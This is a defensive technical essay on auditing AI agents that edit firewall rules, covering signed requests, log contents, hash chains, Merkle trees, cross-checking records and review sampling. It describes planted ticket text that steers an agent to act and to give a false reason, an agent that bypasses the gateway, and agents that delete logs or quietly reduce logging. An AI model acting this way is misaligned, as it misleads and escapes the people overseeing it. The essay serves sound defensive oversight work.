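*aiAuthZ* (Kodathala, 2026) proposes recording the link between a user's message and the agent's tool call when the call is made. Users sign every message to the agent, and each tool call must include the number of the latest verified message. A separate gateway checks this number instead of relying on the agent's statement about who is asking. This prevents an outsider from posing as the user, but if planted text leads the user's agent to act, that action is still linked to the user's message.

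Even a good record may need interpretation. *Foundations for Investigations of Agentic AI Systems* (2026), a forensic study of the agent OpenClaw, sorts actions into those a user directly requested, those the agent inferred from an ambiguous request, those the agent started itself, and those nobody can classify. If an engineer asks an agent to "sort out the broker's connection" and finds a new firewall rule the next day, it is debatable whether the engineer requested that rule.

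### Why the agent's reason proves little

The agent's explanation, in the last row of the sample record, is good evidence of what the language model wrote, but not of why the agent acted. If an outsider plants a sentence in a support ticket saying that the broker's address belongs to criminals, the agent might ask to block the address and give "known criminal address" as its reason without mentioning the ticket.

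The agencies recommend software that flags when an agent's behaviour differs from its stated intentions. This would catch an agent that announced one change and made another, but it would miss the false reason in the broker's case because that reason is consistent with the action.

Investigators can check any facts in the explanation, such as whether a threat feed lists the address. They can also run the agent again with and without the ticket. A single run of each would prove little because, as the agencies point out, an agent may act differently on identical input. But if the agent asked for the block in 18 of 20 runs with the ticket and in one of 20 without it, the ticket very probably influenced the original decision. The company needs a copy of everything the agent read and access to the same model to run this test. Replaying a firewall decision is much easier, since the same rules,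 data and request always give the same answer.

### How much to collect

OpenAI's August 2026 guide gives a minimum list of what to record:

- who started the work, which agent did it and for which task
- the relevant context and policy, with sensitive content reduced or removed
- the tool action and its destination
- required approvals and enforcement decisions
- the result and its material effect
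- links to the company's existing security records

The accountability section of the agencies' guidance focuses more on why such records may fail to explain what happened. Agents can start secondary tasks or create other agents without the operator noticing, and some tools run outside the company's monitoring. In the agencies' example, several agents together approve payments or update records, and an error occurs. Nobody can tell which agent caused it because each handled only part of the job and the logs are fragmented. The agencies therefore want detailed logging by default, one shared log of everything agents send each other, and references showing the sources for key parts of an agent's response.

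The two documents differ most on how much content to keep. The agencies would monitor prompts, memory and internal reasoning, although they warn that the resulting logs are long, repetitive and hard to use. OpenAI warns that storing prompts and context can create privacy obligations, and would keep references and details of decisions but limit the content itself. The records on OpenAI's list are enough to establish what an agent did to a firewall, but finding out whether planted text caused the action requires the fuller records the agencies want. The freight company could keep short records for years and the full text its agent read for 90 days, which would cover most complaints.

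Neither OpenAI's list nor the agencies' accountability advice mentions the tests a change passed or its expiry time, so the company would have to add both fields itself. A firewall block needs an expiry time, although many agent actions don't have one.

### Detecting altered records

An intruder who has opened a port has a good reason to alter the record of it. A *tamper-evident log* can't stop this, but it makes the alteration detectable. The simplest kind is a *hash chain*, in which each record's hash also covers the hash before it:

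*h*ᵢ = *H*(*h*ᵢ₋₁, *r*ᵢ)

Here *r*ᵢ is record *i* and *H* is the hash function. If someone alters record 500, its hash changes, and so does every hash after it. Anyone who recomputes the chain and compares it with the stored hashes will find the first mismatch at record 500.

An intruder who controls the whole log can recompute the later hashes too. Kodathala acknowledges that someone could rewrite his system's entire log undetected unless a copy of the latest hash is stored elsewhere. *A Black Box for Agentic Processes* (2026) similarly points out that if one organization runs both the agents and the log, outsiders still have to trust it. The freight company could send the latest hash to its outside auditor every hour. An intruder could then make undetected changes only to records added since the last hash was sent.

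A hash chain is an inefficient way to prove that one particular record is in a large log, because the checker needs information about many other records. A *Merkle tree* arranges the hashes in pairs instead. transparency.dev's *Verifiable data structures* uses an example with four records:

```
            H
         /     \
       C         G
      / \       / \
     A   B     D   F
     |   |     |   |
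     1   2     3   4
```

A, B, D and F are the hashes of the four records. C is the hash of A and B together, G is the hash of D and F, and H, the *tree head*, is the hash of C and G. Suppose an auditor already has H and wants proof that record 3 is in the log. The company sends the record along with F and C. The auditor hashes the record to get D, hashes D with F to get G, and hashes C with G. If the result is H, record 3 is in the log unaltered.

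The proof needs one hash for each level of the tree, and each extra level doubles the number of records. Twenty levels hold about a million records (2²⁰), so proving that an entry is among them takes about 20 hashes. In *Efficient Data Structures for Tamper-Evident Logging* (2009), Crosby and Wallach reported that proving one event was in a log of 80 million might take 800 megabytes with a hash chain, but took 3 kilobytes with their tree.

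A similar proof shows that a log has only grown since the last check, without any changes to its older records. Laurie, Messeri and Stradling (2021), in *Certificate Transparency Version 2.0*, describe such proofs for public logs of the certificates that identify websites. For a log of a million entries, the proof needs at most 21 hashes. *Right to History* (2026) uses the same kind of log to record AI agents' actions on a computer.

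These proofs help only if somebody asks for them, and Crosby and Wallach stress that nobody will detect tampering in a log that nobody examines. Laurie and colleagues add that a dishonest log operator could show different versions of the log to different people. Their protocol does not prevent this, so auditors would have to compare the tree heads they had received to detect it.

The freight company's agent can make at most 87,600 entries a year under its grant, and a computer can recheck a chain of that length quickly. Merkle trees are more useful for the firewall's decision log, which may gain millions of entries a day, or for showing one record to an insurer without handing over the others.

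Kodathala's system keeps a log that nobody can alter unnoticed, but it also allows for a duty to delete personal data. It encrypts the content and clears it when necessary, while keeping the row and its place in the chain.

### Events that nobody recorded

Neither a hash chain nor a Merkle tree can reveal an event that was never logged. *Agent Flight Recorder* (2026), which describes a tamper-evident log for agents, explicitly excludes completeness from its goals. If the freight company's agent obtained a key to the firewall and made a change without going through the gateway, the gateway's log would pass every test and contain no record of the change.

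To find such changes, the company has to compare the gateway's log with a record that neither the agent nor the gateway writes, such as the firewall's own history of changes. Zhao recommends comparing them in both directions. A change in the firewall's history with no gateway record means that someone bypassed the gateway. A gateway record with no matching change means that the change failed or that someone invented the record. The comparison can't reveal a change that appears in neither record.

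### Authority over the log settings

The agencies' hypothetical patching agent is another confused deputy because it deletes firewall logs at the request of a malicious insider who isn't in the privileged IT group and could not have deleted them directly.

A hash chain with its latest hash stored elsewhere would reveal the deletion but would not restore the records. The company also needs a copy of them on a machine that the agent cannot reach.

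Neither measure covers an agent that can change the log *settings*. Such an agent could leave every existing record alone and still prevent new ones by:

- turning off logging for one firewall rule
- sending new records to a server that nobody reads
- shortening the time that the company keeps records
- adding a rule that drops certain decisions

A change that reduces logging can look like routine maintenance, and an agent told to cut storage costs might make one without any prompting from an insider. In Open Policy Agent, the rules for dropping and masking log entries are written as policy, so someone with permission to edit any policy may also be able to edit those rules.

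The right to change log settings and the right to change firewall rules should belong to different accounts, and no agent should have both. The PCI Security Standards Council's *Payment Card Industry Data Security Standard* (2024), which covers companies that handle payment cards, similarly advises that people who administer access control should not also administer audit functions. The system should record any change to log settings under the old settings before the change takes effect, so that the log includes any decision to stop logging.

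### Periodic reviews

The card standard requires companies to review the configuration of firewalls and similar controls at least once every six months. It suggests more frequent reviews for companies that make many changes, and it allows automated reviews.

If an agent adds 340 temporary blocks a day, it will add about 62,000 in the six months between reviews, and nearly all of them will have expired by the next review. Reviewers who examine only the current configuration won't see the expired blocks. They can find rules that should no longer exist, but they need the records of the agent's changes to judge how it has behaved.

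A configuration review should look for unused rules, which firewalls can identify by counting the connections that match each rule. A count of zero does not prove that a rule is unnecessary, because some rules exist for a monthly connection, a yearly audit or an emergency. A rule may also match nothing because a broader rule above it handles all the connections it would match. A semantic comparison can show whether deleting the lower rule would change any decision. If not, that rule is safe to delete as long as the rules above it stay the same.

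Reviewers should also look for temporary exceptions that are still in force because a timer failed or someone kept renewing them. An exception whose owner has left the company needs a new owner or an end date.

Permissions accumulate in the same way. An account that needed permission to write rules when a playbook first ran may still have it a year later. Reviewers can check which permissions each account has used and remove the rest. They should then repeat the analysis of role assignments, because two individually harmless additions since the last review may have created a chain.

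The card standard requires companies to review employees' access every six months, but lets them set the interval for system accounts based on their own risk analysis. An agent's service account would presumably count as a system account, so a company could review its agent less often than its clerks, even though the agent can change the firewall and the clerks can't. A quarterly review would be more sensible, and a new model or tool should also require fresh authorization.

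That review should cover the agent's grant as well as its account. Reviewers would confirm that only one rule uses agent-blocks and that this rule still refuses traffic. They would also count the blocks that hit legitimate users and check how close the agent came to its limits. If it never added more than four entries in an hour, even during attacks, the company could cut the hourly limit from ten to five, halving the number of addresses a hijacked agent could block. The agent may collect figures for this review, but someone should check them against the firewall's history.

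### How many changes to examine

Nobody has time to reread 340 blocks a day, but a random sample can show whether mistakes are common. If a share *p* of changes is faulty and a reviewer examines *n* of them, chosen at random from a much larger number, the probability of finding at least one faulty change is

1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ.

If 2% of changes are faulty, a review of 150 random changes has a 1 − 0.98¹⁵⁰, or about 95%, chance of including at least one faulty change. If the reviewer finds no faults, the company can be fairly confident that fewer than 2% of the changes are faulty. Testing for a fault rate of *p* with the same confidence takes roughly 3/*p* reviews, so a rate of 0.1% requires about 3,000.

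The formula holds only if the reviewer recognizes every faulty change. A reviewer who overlooks half of them has only a 78% chance of finding one among 150 changes. Examining 150 changes carefully is therefore better than skimming 300. The changes also have to come from the whole period, because 150 from one quiet afternoon would show little about how the agent behaves during an attack.

Sampling is a poor way to find rare, severe mistakes. Suppose the agent adds 10,200 blocks in a month, and one of them cuts the company off from its bank. A sample of 150 has about a 1.5% chance of including that block. To have a 95% chance of catching it, the company would need to review 95% of the month's blocks.

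A change needs a full review if it loosens access, alters anyone's administrative rights, or affects log settings, the never-block list or the agent's grant. Such changes should be a small share of the total, so a second person can examine each one even if somebody approved it beforehand. Software should identify them by comparing the policy before and after the change, instead of relying on the agent's description.

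The reviewer should draw the random sample from the firewall's own history, because the gateway's log omits any change that bypassed the gateway.
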